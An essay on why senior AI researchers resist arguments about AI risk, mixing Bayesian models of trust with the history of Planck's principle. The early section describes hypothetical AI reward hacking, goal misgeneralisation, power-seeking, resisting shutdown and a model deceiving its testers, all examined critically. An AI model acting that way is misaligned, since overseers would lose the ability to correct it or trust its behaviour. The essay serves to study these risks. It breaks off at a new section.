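# Changing the minds of established researchers about AI safety

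## The disagreement among AI researchers and what counts as a changed mind

Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could one day cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent collapse or disempowerment of humanity) at effectively zero. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, also cautions that experts differ widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control, according to Inside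 Privacy's summary.

People worried about AI safety have spent years trying to persuade those who aren't. Several have the impression that professors, unlike students, don't listen. Testing this requires specifying which arguments the professors hear, what would count as persuading them, and who counts as senior.

### The two arguments

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Engineers often cannot write down precisely what they want, so during training they reward the system for something measurable instead, and the system can earn that reward without doing what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) recounts the case of a simulated agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked dry. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Training can also produce a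 goal that matches the intended one only in the training environment. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began hoarding keys when it was in an environment with many of them. Worried researchers argue that a gap between the intended goal and the learned one, though harmless in these small cases, could do a great deal of harm if a far more capable system were running a company or a laboratory. They add that the designers may not find the gap beforehand, because large models are hard to interpret.

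The most immediate reply is that AI is a tool and will do what people tell it to do. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, met this intuition repeatedly, usually alongside the view that deliberate misuse is the bigger danger. Thorstad develops the reply by contrasting the tomato agent, which understood nothing about gardens, with language models, which have a good grasp of what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine itself superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the trials. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. Such an answer is good evidence that the model can recognise what people want, but weaker evidence about how an agent will behave deep into a long task that rewards acting against those wishes. Thorstad's second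 point, which does not depend on the chat, is that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overrates green tea is misaligned but harmless, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the misalignment would be large.

The second argument, instrumental convergence, is the claim that systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. (Some interviewers call it "instrumental incentives".) A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so if it reasons well about means and ends, it has a reason to prevent that, even with no fear of death. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses this example, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and observes that it works equally well for a machine that makes paperclips. The same reasoning applies to money, information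 and computing power, which help with nearly any goal. The two arguments support each other. The alignment problem is a reason to expect some systems to have the wrong goals, and instrumental convergence is a reason to think that even a mundane wrong goal could bring a system into conflict with people.

The everyday objection is that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," as Field worded it to AI experts after working through 42 recorded interviews. Researchers who worry about AI risk think this misses the point, because their argument concerns systems that can foresee being switched off. Thorstad's objection is harder to answer. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The example separates three claims: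 that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will in fact pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most of the usual reasoning supports only the first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if resisting shutdown is a useful subgoal, getting from there to disaster takes a further premise, such as that the agent places no value on human welfare for its own sake.

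Tarsney defends part of the argument for catastrophe. Tarsney assumes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals, draws those goals at random without favouring any outcome, and asks whether the agent would more likely than not seek power. In several precise senses, it would. But Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so the result predicts nothing in many situations. It predicts more when the agent has a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney does not claim that the whole argument succeeds, and is unsure how much weight to give it.

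That larger case has other steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad sets it out, has six: it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will scale up to the disempowerment of all humanity; and that would be an existential catastrophe. A researcher can accept both of the arguments above and still doubt a later step. For example, they might grant that some systems will seek power but doubt that those systems would get enough of it. A study that measures only whether researchers agree with an argument therefore provides little evidence about whether they are alarmed about the outcome, and vice versa.

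### Who does the persuading, and why they want professors

Much of the effort has gone into community messaging, which sends one message to many people. Examples are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (2023), which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Others have tried dialogue, in which the persuader answers the listener's own objections. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, talked with between 100 and 200 academics, from undergraduates to senior faculty. Arkose, a small nonprofit, held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money.

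An established researcher is someone with an independent research record, such as a professor or a senior scientist in industry. Established researchers are fewer and busier than students, but Hobbhahn argues for approaching them because they teach the next generation, review papers, decide on funding, and set many of the field's research agendas. Even a professor who never works on AI safety can make it possible or very difficult for a student to write a thesis on it, depending on whether the professor considers it a reasonable subject or science fiction. In its appeal for funds, Arkose gave a more direct reason, which was a shortage of people who combine strong machine learning credentials with a deep understanding of the risk. It counted bringing forward a professor's involvement by one to three months as a great outcome.

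This kind of influence can help or harm AI safety work. When a reader asked why funders had turned Arkose down, one guess given in reply was that funders might fear clumsy outreach would leave senior people less interested than before. Putting off a professor can do more harm than losing one student recruit, because the professor may go on to review grant applications for another twenty years.

### Four things that "changing someone's mind" can mean

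Persuaders and their critics often talk past each other because they count different results as a changed mind. A researcher may understand an argument well enough to restate it in a form its supporters would accept. They may believe it and raise the probability they give to its conclusion. Forecasters call any change in probability in response to evidence or argument "updating". The researcher may also say publicly that they believe the argument, or change their work because of it.

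A researcher can change her mind about AI risk without changing her public position or her work. In an invented example, a former student sends Anna Weber, a professor of computer vision, a paper on the alignment problem. She raises her objections over two lunches, and the student answers most of them. Her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century rises from 1% to 10%, and she tells her husband that this alarms her. She does not sign an open letter circulating at the time, because it asks for a halt to the training of large models and she thinks a halt would fail. She also keeps working on tumour detection, because her grant funds that work for three more years, four doctoral students depend on it, and she doubts she would be good at alignment research. Three years later, her publications are the same as they would have been if she had never discussed the paper.

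Weber has understood and believed, but she has done neither of the other two things. This is not irrational, because what she ought to work on depends on her skills and obligations as well as on the size of the risk. A survey of beliefs would show a tenfold increase and count her as a remarkable success, while a count of signatures or papers would show no change. Real cases like hers seem to be common. Hobbhahn found that people who agreed the problem was serious and knew they could contribute still rarely changed what they did. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that some months later, about half of the interviewees described a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% described a new action at work.

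People also don't have to pass through the four in order. Hobbhahn also met researchers who wanted to present their existing topic as AI safety without altering it much, which doesn't require any belief about catastrophe. An engineer might join a safety team because the job is interesting, and someone might sign a statement out of loyalty to a colleague.

### Measuring seniority

The impression that professors do not listen is about seniority, which researchers can measure in at least four ways: age, years since a first publication or degree, h-index, and the post a person holds. These measures overlap less than one might expect.

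Birth dates are hard to find, so studies of scientific careers usually substitute "academic age", the length of a person's research career. *Research Method Usage across Academic Ages in Library and Information Science* (2026) describes two ways to measure it, counting from the first publication or from the first publication after the doctorate. In *Academic vs. biological age in research on academic careers*, Kwiek and Roszka (2022) compared years since first publication with the true ages of more than 20,000 Polish academics. In computer science the correlation was 0.72, which leaves about half of the variation in age unexplained. Among full professors across all fields it was only 0.34. Part of that drop occurs because correlations shrink in any group whose members are of similar age. The rest is probably because many older Polish professors began publishing in internationally indexed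 journals late in their careers. One economist in the data, a full professor since 2012, was 52 years old in 2017 but had an academic age of two.

The h-index mixes the length of a career with its success. The physicist J. E. Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005), defined it as the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. In Hirsch's simplest model a scientist publishes p papers a year, and each paper then gains c citations a year. After n years

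$$h = \frac{c}{1 + c/p}\, n$$

so someone who publishes two papers a year, each gaining two citations a year, reaches an h-index of 20 after 20 years. The index never falls, and for a steady worker it rises in a straight line, but the slope varies enormously. Hirsch thought a slope of 1 the mark of a successful physicist and a slope of 2 the mark of an outstanding one. An h-index of 40 might therefore belong to a solid researcher near retirement or to a star of 45. Hirsch adds that people in highly topical areas reach values that people outside the mainstream cannot. In AI, then, a high h-index may partly record closeness to whatever is advancing fastest, and that could affect a person's view of the risk quite apart from seniority.

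Job titles have their own trouble, since they mean different things in different countries and industry has no professors.

The choice of seniority measure can change the answer even within a single study. Gates found that age, estimated from graduation dates, made little difference to whether the 97 interviewees accepted the two arguments; those who rejected them were, if anything, a couple of years younger. The rejecters also had lower h-indexes on average, so the more cited researchers were more sympathetic. People of higher professional rank were more likely to have heard of alignment. Hobbhahn, by contrast, found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though this was based on a handful of conversations.

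### The claim under test

Gates gave the fullest statement of the common view in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), in personal notes written just after doing the interviews. In Gates's view, older people with established careers resist change more than younger ones because they have "more formalized world models". A world model is a person's connected set of beliefs about how AI works, how fast it will advance and how society will respond, and a new argument has to fit into it. On this view, established researchers need dialogue tailored to the individual, or at least to the type of individual, and a message that wins over a student will not be enough. Gates also thinks the persuader matters, and compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open one of them is, whatever the quality of the arguments. In a later comment on outreach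 to experienced researchers, Gates warned that status hierarchies among them are more complicated than they look from outside.

If researchers are hard to persuade because of their existing world models, then a doctoral student who has thought hard about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most human cognitive work) should be as difficult to move as a professor, and a professor who has never considered the subject should be fairly easy. If the relationship between the two people matters most, the apparent effect of career stage might come from who usually tries to persuade whom. Hobbhahn was junior to every professor in those conversations and lists the imbalance of power and experience as one possible reason for the dismissals. A fair test would have to vary one of these factors while holding the others constant, which almost never happens in natural conversations.

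A professor who does not change their mind may be right. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with its premises. That is surely true of some people, but not of Thorstad, who has worked through the formal theorems about power-seeking in detail and finds that they fall short of what the argument needs. Another explanation, which Hobbhahn offers, is that dismissive professors have watched several waves of excitement about AI come and go and have learned to discount large claims. That habit could mislead them badly if this wave is different, but their experience is still evidence, and a student who agrees within an hour may have less of it.

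## Theory: why one argument can move a student and leave a professor unmoved

When an argument alarms a student but not a professor, the professor may be biased, or the two may have reasoned in the same way from different prior beliefs. In the second case, only the difference in prior beliefs needs explaining. Simple probability theory helps to tell the two cases apart.

### One argument, two listeners

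Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person changes a probability after receiving evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for instance, is odds of 0.25. The rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, since it would turn up just as often either way.

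In a conversation, the evidence is that the speaker has produced a convincing argument. Its worth depends on the speaker, because some people can make a convincing case for anything. Take an invented example. A reliable speaker has a convincing argument with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An unreliable speaker has one with probability 0.8 either way. Let r be the listener's trust, meaning the probability the listener gives to the speaker's being reliable. If the claim is true, the probability of a convincing argument is 0.8 whoever is speaking. If the claim is false, it is 0.2r + 0.8(1 − r), which comes to 0.8 − 0.6r. So

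$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{0.8}{0.8 - 0.6r}$$

| Listener | Probability before | Trust (r) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 20% | 0.9 | 3.1 | 43% |
| Professor | 2% | 0.9 | 3.1 | 6% |
| Distrustful professor | 2% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.3% |

The student's odds and the trusting professor's odds both roughly tripled, although the student gained 23 percentage points and the professor only 4. If we measure persuasion in percentage points, people who start with low probabilities will seem hardly to move, even if they are as open to argument as everyone else. Anna Weber, the invented professor of computer vision who went from 1% to 10%, multiplied her odds by 11. The same increase in odds would take a student from 20% to 73%. In the table, only the distrustful professor gave the argument less weight than the student did, because of distrust rather than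 seniority itself.

The rule also counts each piece of evidence only once. A professor who thought through the alignment problem years ago has already changed their view as much as it warranted, so hearing about it again should not change their view further. Gates found that people of higher rank were more likely to have heard of alignment, so some unmoved professors may have updated earlier.

With the same numbers, a poor pitch can do harm. If a speaker with trust of 0.9 offers no convincing argument, that is evidence against the claim, because a reliable speaker would probably have had one if the claim were true. The student's confidence in the claim should then fall from 20% to about 6%.

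All of this assumes that the listener has a probability to multiply, and many AI researchers may not. Some give almost no weight to abstract arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and they may never seriously consider human extinction as a possible outcome. They will still write "5%" if asked for a number on a questionnaire, but that number may not guide anything they do.

### Trust in the speaker

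The worked example is a special case of a more general rule that Noor and Yang (2026) derive in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They start from a short list of requirements on rational choice, which together force a person to apply Bayes' rule to information exactly as the source describes it. They then drop the requirement that only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, and not how rare the message was. Without it, a person mixes the source's account of where a message came from with a private alternative account, and weights the source's account by trust. One alternative Noor and Yang consider is that the sender sends the favourable message whatever the truth. A sceptical professor might well see a full-time advocate for AI safety this way.

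Distrust limits how much a speaker can change a listener's mind. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that increasingly strong evidence from a fully reliable source moves a listener towards certainty, but the listener's belief levels off if the source is only partly reliable. In the invented example, suppose that a reliable speaker could never make a convincing case for a false claim. The likelihood ratio would then be 1/(1 − r), which is 1.25 for the distrustful professor, enough to raise belief from 2% to 2.5%. Strengthening the argument would have almost no effect here until trust improves.

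People's intuitions seem to roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues had 97 sixth-form students rate arguments such as the claim that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. There were either one or fifty experiments, reported in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students gave higher ratings when there were fifty experiments and when the source was *Science*, and the extra experiments raised ratings more when the source was *Science*.

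More arguments from the same person run into the same ceiling. If reliability is a fixed trait of the speaker and r is 0.9, one person can't multiply the odds by more than 10, however many arguments they make. Two independent convincing arguments from that person multiply the odds by 6.4 and take the professor from 2% to 12%. Two such arguments from unrelated people, one from each, multiply the odds by 9.5 and take the professor to 16%.

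Trust also changes during the conversation. In Noor and Yang's account, it falls whenever the message was less likely if the source is truthful than if the listener's alternative theory is right. In the invented example, hearing the convincing argument lowers the student's trust from 0.9 to 0.78 and the professor's from 0.9 to 0.70, because the professor thought the claim less likely to begin with. The trust of someone who already gave the claim 90% barely changes. The speaker's next argument therefore starts at a greater disadvantage with the professor. Noor and Yang prove that distrust can produce a pattern of this kind, which an onlooker would probably call confirmation bias, even in people who follow Bayes' rule throughout.

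Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave people simple claims, some expected (drinking plenty is a good remedy for a severe cough) and some unexpected (Valium is). In two experiments, expected claims raised ratings of the speaker's reliability. Unexpected claims lowered them in one experiment and gave an inconclusive result in the other. In a further experiment, participants found a speaker's second claim less convincing after an unexpected first claim than after an expected one. Neither group differed clearly from a neutral comparison group, so it is hard to say whether the unexpected claim lowered trust in the speaker or the expected one raised it. Still, the result gives an unknown speaker some reason not to begin with the claim that AI could cause human extinction.

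How much the speaker's credibility matters depends on what the speaker contributes. Collins and colleagues distinguish a speaker whose endorsement is itself the evidence from one who passes on evidence that exists independently. An AI professor can check a proof or rerun an experiment, so needs to know little about who supplied it. But the claim that laboratories will deploy dangerous systems because they are racing each other rests on judgement about companies and governments. A computer vision specialist has no obvious way to check that claim, so has to rely more on the speaker.

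Strong distrust can even reverse a message's effect. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants believed some claims less after an untrustworthy person asserted them. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* (2025) describes a real-world analogue in which Cook and Lewandowsky found that scientific information about climate change made American conservatives doubt climate change more. Their explanation was that the conservatives thought the information was fraudulent, and took the need for fraud as a further sign that the claim was false. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI companies exaggerate dangers to make their products sound powerful could treat each new warning as more marketing.

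When many people discount each other in this way, a field can split. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulate scientists who gather evidence but treat it as uncertain when it comes from someone whose beliefs differ from their own. Stable camps can form even though every scientist wants to find the truth. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models trust that depends on agreement across several topics at once. In that model, people whose beliefs are far apart update on each other's evidence weakly, not at all or in the wrong direction. If real researchers behave like this, a professor who disagrees with AI safety advocates about something unrelated, such as whether language models understand anything, could learn less from them about risk.

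### How a world model protects a belief

A listener may trust the speaker completely and still not change their mind, because they weigh the argument against everything else they believe. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe, for example, has six steps. A listener who gives each step a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole case 26% (0.8⁶). Another listener also gives five of the steps 80%, but gives only 5% to the claim that power-seeking by AI systems would scale up to the disempowerment of all humanity. That listener should give the whole case 1.6%.

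A persuader who spends an hour raising one of the other steps from 80% to 95% will move that total to 1.9%. Raising the doubted step to 50% would move it to 16%. The doubted step is this listener's crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. A talk to a large audience can't find each person's crux, and this is probably the best theoretical reason to prefer dialogue for people with worked-out world models. (Multiplying the steps can also mislead in the other direction. The product is the probability of one particular route to catastrophe, and a sceptic who has found its weak link has not yet said anything about other routes.)

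World models also affect what people conclude from evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is. They agree about the board and about chess, but draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they differ on a side assumption.

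Jern and colleagues apply this to an older experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had contained safely. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became surer that it was dangerous. Supporters may have assumed that breakdowns are inevitable and that a good plant contains them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant wouldn't break down. AI researchers could easily divide in the same way over a laboratory that catches a model deceiving its testers and withholds it from release. Some would focus on the model's deception, while others would conclude that the testing works. To change the minds of those who trust the testing, you would have to discuss how many deceptive models it misses, because more examples of models being caught would only make them more confident.

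Researchers can also maintain a view through a string of contrary results by revising a side assumption each time. When AI passes a test that a sceptic thought beyond it, the sceptic may decide that the test was a poor measure of intelligence. If a predicted danger fails to appear, a worried researcher may decide that the systems were not yet capable enough. Either revision can be correct, but each one should make the researcher somewhat less confident in their world model, because a model that needs a new exception for every result predicted those results badly. They should also become more confident in a rival model that predicted the results correctly.

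### When honest reasoners move apart

Jern and colleagues prove that two people can see the same evidence and rationally become more confident in opposite views, which psychologists long treated as irrational. They consider people who agree on how every factor in a situation affects every other and differ only in their starting beliefs. If background factors affect the evidence only through the disputed claim, both people must move in the same direction. If some background factor affects the evidence by another path, as the colour of the pieces did in the chess game, they can move in opposite directions. In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, between 5% and 12% of such cases produced divergence.

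One of Jern and colleagues' examples fits scientific disputes well. Alice gives 80% to the claim that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob gives it 20%. Each thinks most experts hold the opposite view, and that experts' studies lean towards what experts already believe. Both then read two studies with opposite results. With the numbers that Jern and colleagues assume, Alice's confidence in the claim should rise to about 88% and Bob's should fall to about 12%, because each has good reason to put the opposing study down partly to expert bias. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants in the original death penalty experiment reasoned this way, only that the results can't rule it out.

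Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, works out how far such divergence can go. By a known theorem, shared evidence can't push people's beliefs apart in this way when they agree on what the evidence means and disagree over a single question. With several linked questions, it can push people apart on every question at once. Danenberg's main example is about economic and immigration policy, but it carries over to AI. Suppose the questions are whether AI systems will soon be able to run a company unaided and whether current safety methods will fail. A sceptic assigns a probability of 37.5% to neither happening, 12.5% to both, and 25% to each happening without the other. Evidence that the methods will fail if and only if systems become that capable rules out the two mixed outcomes, which leaves the sceptic with 75% for neither and 25% for both.

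The sceptic's probability on each question has fallen from 37.5% to 25%, while that of a worried researcher with the mirror-image starting beliefs has risen from 62.5% to 75%. They have polarized on both questions. But if catastrophe requires both things to happen, the sceptic's probability of it has doubled, from 12.5% to 25%. A questionnaire with separate questions about capability and safety methods would make the sceptic look more sceptical, even though their probability of catastrophe has risen.

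Talking for long enough doesn't guarantee agreement either. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they have identical starting beliefs, know each other's current probabilities, and know each other to be rational. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. For example, a robotics professor and a philosophy student have learned different things about what machines can do.

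Experiments have tested whether people actually diverge when they should. Jern and colleagues had 417 people diagnose an imaginary patient from a chart of how common four diseases were, and then showed them two contradictory test results. In one version, the results should have made a Bayesian more certain of the initial diagnosis. When participants had to say which test they believed, 43% became more certain, against 22% in a control group whose certainty should not have changed. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people and got 45% against 31%, but the average change in belief was no larger than in the control group. Their participants polarized less than perfect reasoners would have, perhaps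 because they could keep only a couple of possibilities in mind at a time.

Evidence also seems to harden people's views fairly rarely outside such puzzles. In *Contested science* (2021), about 12% of participants became more extreme after seeing evidence on climate change, and about 9% did so on nanotechnology. If AI researchers are similar, a persuader should expect many more of them to move slightly or not at all than to harden their views.

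Under Bayes' rule, you cannot know in advance which way a conversation will move you. If a good argument would raise the probability a professor assigns to a claim, the lack of one must lower it. The possible changes, weighted by how likely the professor thinks they are, must cancel out. A professor who expects to become more sceptical whether a student argues well or badly is not responding to what the student says. The same is true of a worried researcher who would count both a model's good behaviour and its misbehaviour as signs of danger. Some philosophers defend predictable shifts in belief, but they have to give up standard Bayesian assumptions to do so.

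### Rival explanations of senior resistance

If established researchers turn out to resist an argument more than their low starting probabilities can explain, there are several possible reasons, and some excuse the resistance much more than others.

One reason is experience of failed hype, which Hobbhahn suspected was behind some professors' dismissiveness. In Bayesian terms, they have learned that excitement is common even when no breakthrough is near, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A student who has seen only the current round has always seen excitement and progress together. It is rational for the professor to discount excitement, but not to discount things that earlier rounds never produced, such as a system that does work no machine could do before. Decades of premature forecasts are also mostly evidence about when very capable AI will arrive, and much weaker evidence about whether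 people could control it.

Invested skills and status are a different kind of obstacle. Like Weber, a professor can find the arguments convincing and still reasonably keep working on the same topic. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming an authority on one method has more to lose by switching. Keeping quiet can also be sensible for the individual, though it may be bad for everyone else. In the simulations of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a wish to conform can keep scientists divided and may help false beliefs persist. The paper presents this only as a possibility, and many of its results depend on the model's settings. But this is easy to imagine in a department where each professor worries privately and assumes from the others' silence that they aren't worried.

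In motivated reasoning, what people stand to gain or lose affects what they believe. People tend to hold on to beliefs that benefit them, and *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation* (2023) notes that they may invent side hypotheses to accommodate conflicting information. This is irrational as a way of finding out what is true, although Gelpí and colleagues point out that it may still serve the person's interests. A capabilities researcher who sees no danger in capabilities research can easily be suspected of motivated reasoning, but so can a safety researcher whose salary, friends and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real.

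There is little direct evidence here for motivated reasoning. In a second experiment with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues told some participants that one of the possible answers would mean a 5% rise in their taxes. This made no detectable difference to how participants revised their beliefs after seeing the test results, and models without motivated reasoning fitted the data better. People have much less at stake in an imaginary tax rise than in a career, so the experiment doesn't settle much about professors. In exploratory analyses, participants' sense of how much the problem affected them was related to the beliefs they held before the tests. If motives act at that stage, they would affect a professor's starting probability, and the professor's response to a new argument might still look entirely fair.

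Low trust in a junior or outside speaker is partly reasonable, because experience usually makes people better judges of technical claims. It is less clear how much this applies to AI risk, because nobody has a long record of correct predictions about systems more capable than people. A listener can also take distrust too far by counting one disagreement as two pieces of evidence. For example, a professor might judge a student unreliable for believing in AI catastrophe, then doubt AI catastrophe even more because the people who believe in it are unreliable.

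### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions about who will resist, what will help, and whether resistance will show in beliefs or actions.

| Explanation | Who should resist most | What should help | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting probability and nothing else | Nobody, if changes are in odds | Any good argument | Small changes in percentage points |
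| Experience of failed hype | People who were in AI during earlier disappointments, whatever their rank | Working demonstrations more than abstract arguments | Doubt about all dramatic claims for AI, hopeful ones included |
| Invested skills and status | People with the most to lose by changing topic or speaking out | Funding, and problems that use their existing skills | Public statements and choice of work, much more than private belief |
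| Motivated reasoning | People whose income or identity depends on the answer, on either side | Making the conclusion less costly to accept | Private belief as well as action |
| Low trust in the speaker | People who see the speaker as junior or as an outsider | The same argument from a respected colleague | Belief about the steps they cannot check themselves |

Anonymous surveys can help separate status from the other explanations. If professors privately give much the same probabilities as students but rarely sign statements or change their research, the most likely reasons are invested skills and status. If their private probabilities are also lower, status alone can't explain the difference, and the other explanations have to be considered. An experimenter could test trust by giving the same text to similar researchers under different authors' names. Their responses should differ between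 names if trust is the reason, but differ little or not at all if the reason is experience of hype.

Age is a poor guide to which of these obstacles a researcher faces. A physicist who moves into machine learning at 55 has status but no memory of earlier waves in AI. A 30-year-old engineer with shares in an AI company has little seniority but a strong motive to dismiss the risks. Retirement is more informative, because it removes much of what a professor stands to lose but leaves their memories of those earlier waves. Someone who speaks up after retiring should report having been worried for years if status was the obstacle, but should have become worried only recently if the obstacle was motivated reasoning.

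## Evidence from earlier sciences on age and the acceptance of new ideas

The belief that senior scientists can't be persuaded is much older than the argument about AI. People who hold it usually cite the physicist Max Planck, who wrote late in life that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. This claim, also phrased as "science advances one funeral at a time", is now known as Planck's principle.

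Planck had a personal grievance about the reception of his 1879 doctoral thesis in Munich, which built on Rudolf Clausius's work on thermodynamics. *Water ascent in trees and lianas* (Bentrup, 2016) quotes Planck's recollection that the thesis had no impact at all. Hermann von Helmholtz apparently never read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of the same ideas in the work of Clausius and J. Willard Gibbs, and wrote to Gibbs to say so. He seems to have been open to the ideas but not to the unknown student who wrote about them, so Planck's case fits distrust of junior researchers at least as well as it fits the view that minds close with age.

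### Darwin and plate tectonics

The philosopher David Hull tested the principle with Tessner and Diamond in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They checked whether 67 British scientists had accepted the evolution of species by 1869, ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, a correlation below about 0.32. Older scientists could well have held out somewhat more often, but a scientist's age would have been a poor guide to their view. Diamond later found that age also had a weak influence on whether economic historians accepted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past.

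Messeri (1988) compared when geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, and found that older geologists adopted it sooner than younger ones. In *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) call the overall evidence on Planck's principle mixed. They suggest that the older geologists had the job security to take up an unorthodox view. This is a guess, but if it's right, tenure can make a professor easier to persuade than a postdoc.

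The speed of the change is also hard to explain by the deaths of older geologists. The physicist Trefil writes that geologists gave up the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years, once magnetic measurements of the ocean floor began arriving in the mid-1960s. If a career lasts forty years, only about an eighth of a profession is replaced in five, so most of the geologists who changed their minds must have been working throughout.

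Participants disagree about how good the evidence was at the time. Trefil calls the data overwhelming. *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), by a scientist who took part, says that the community adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it, and put aside several observations that seemed to contradict it. Established researchers accepted this incomplete case quickly because the theory was immediately useful to them, accounting for so many of their own measurements at once.

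### What happens to a field when its star dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the slogan against actual deaths in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to collect the most similar articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and treated each collection as a small subfield. They then compared how these 3,076 subfields changed after the death with how 31,142 subfields with living eminent scientists changed over the same years.

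After a star died, the number of papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. Within five years the rise had offset the fall. The extra papers were also unusually influential. The number of papers by these non-collaborators that reached the most-cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

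The details don't match Planck's account, though theover­all result seems to support it. The people who moved in were mostly outsiders to the subfield and not necessarily young. They worked on its usual questions with newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers generally did not overturn earlier work. They published no more in total than they would have otherwise, so their additional papers in the star's subfield meant fewer papers in others.

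Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away because the mere prospect of challenging a luminary put them off. The increase in outsiders' papers after a star's death depended on how eminent the star had been. Their papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, and by about 4%, which could easily be chance, after the death of one below the median. Far too few stars held gatekeeping positions for blocking to explain the result. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three edited a journal.

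The star's network seems to have become important afterwards. Among the more cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more collaborators sat on them. Outsiders also entered less readily where the existing papers were very similar to one another. These are only correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance. The data also can't rule out every form of resistance by the stars themselves, since a harsh anonymous review leaves no public record. Still, the stars need not have been stubborn to produce this result, because newcomers could have been too intimidated to try even when the star would have welcomed their ideas.

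If AI is similar, a famous sceptic could keep people out of safety research without opposing any of them, because a young researcher may not want to stake a career on a problem that the field's leading figure considers imaginary. Persuading that figure in private would then change little until other people heard about it. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields with a different structure. They expect insiders to keep more control where frontier research needs expensive equipment, as much AI research now does.

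### Evidence from citations

The largest recent studies use citation databases. These cover millions of careers but record only what scientists publish and cite, which is an imperfect measure of what they believe.

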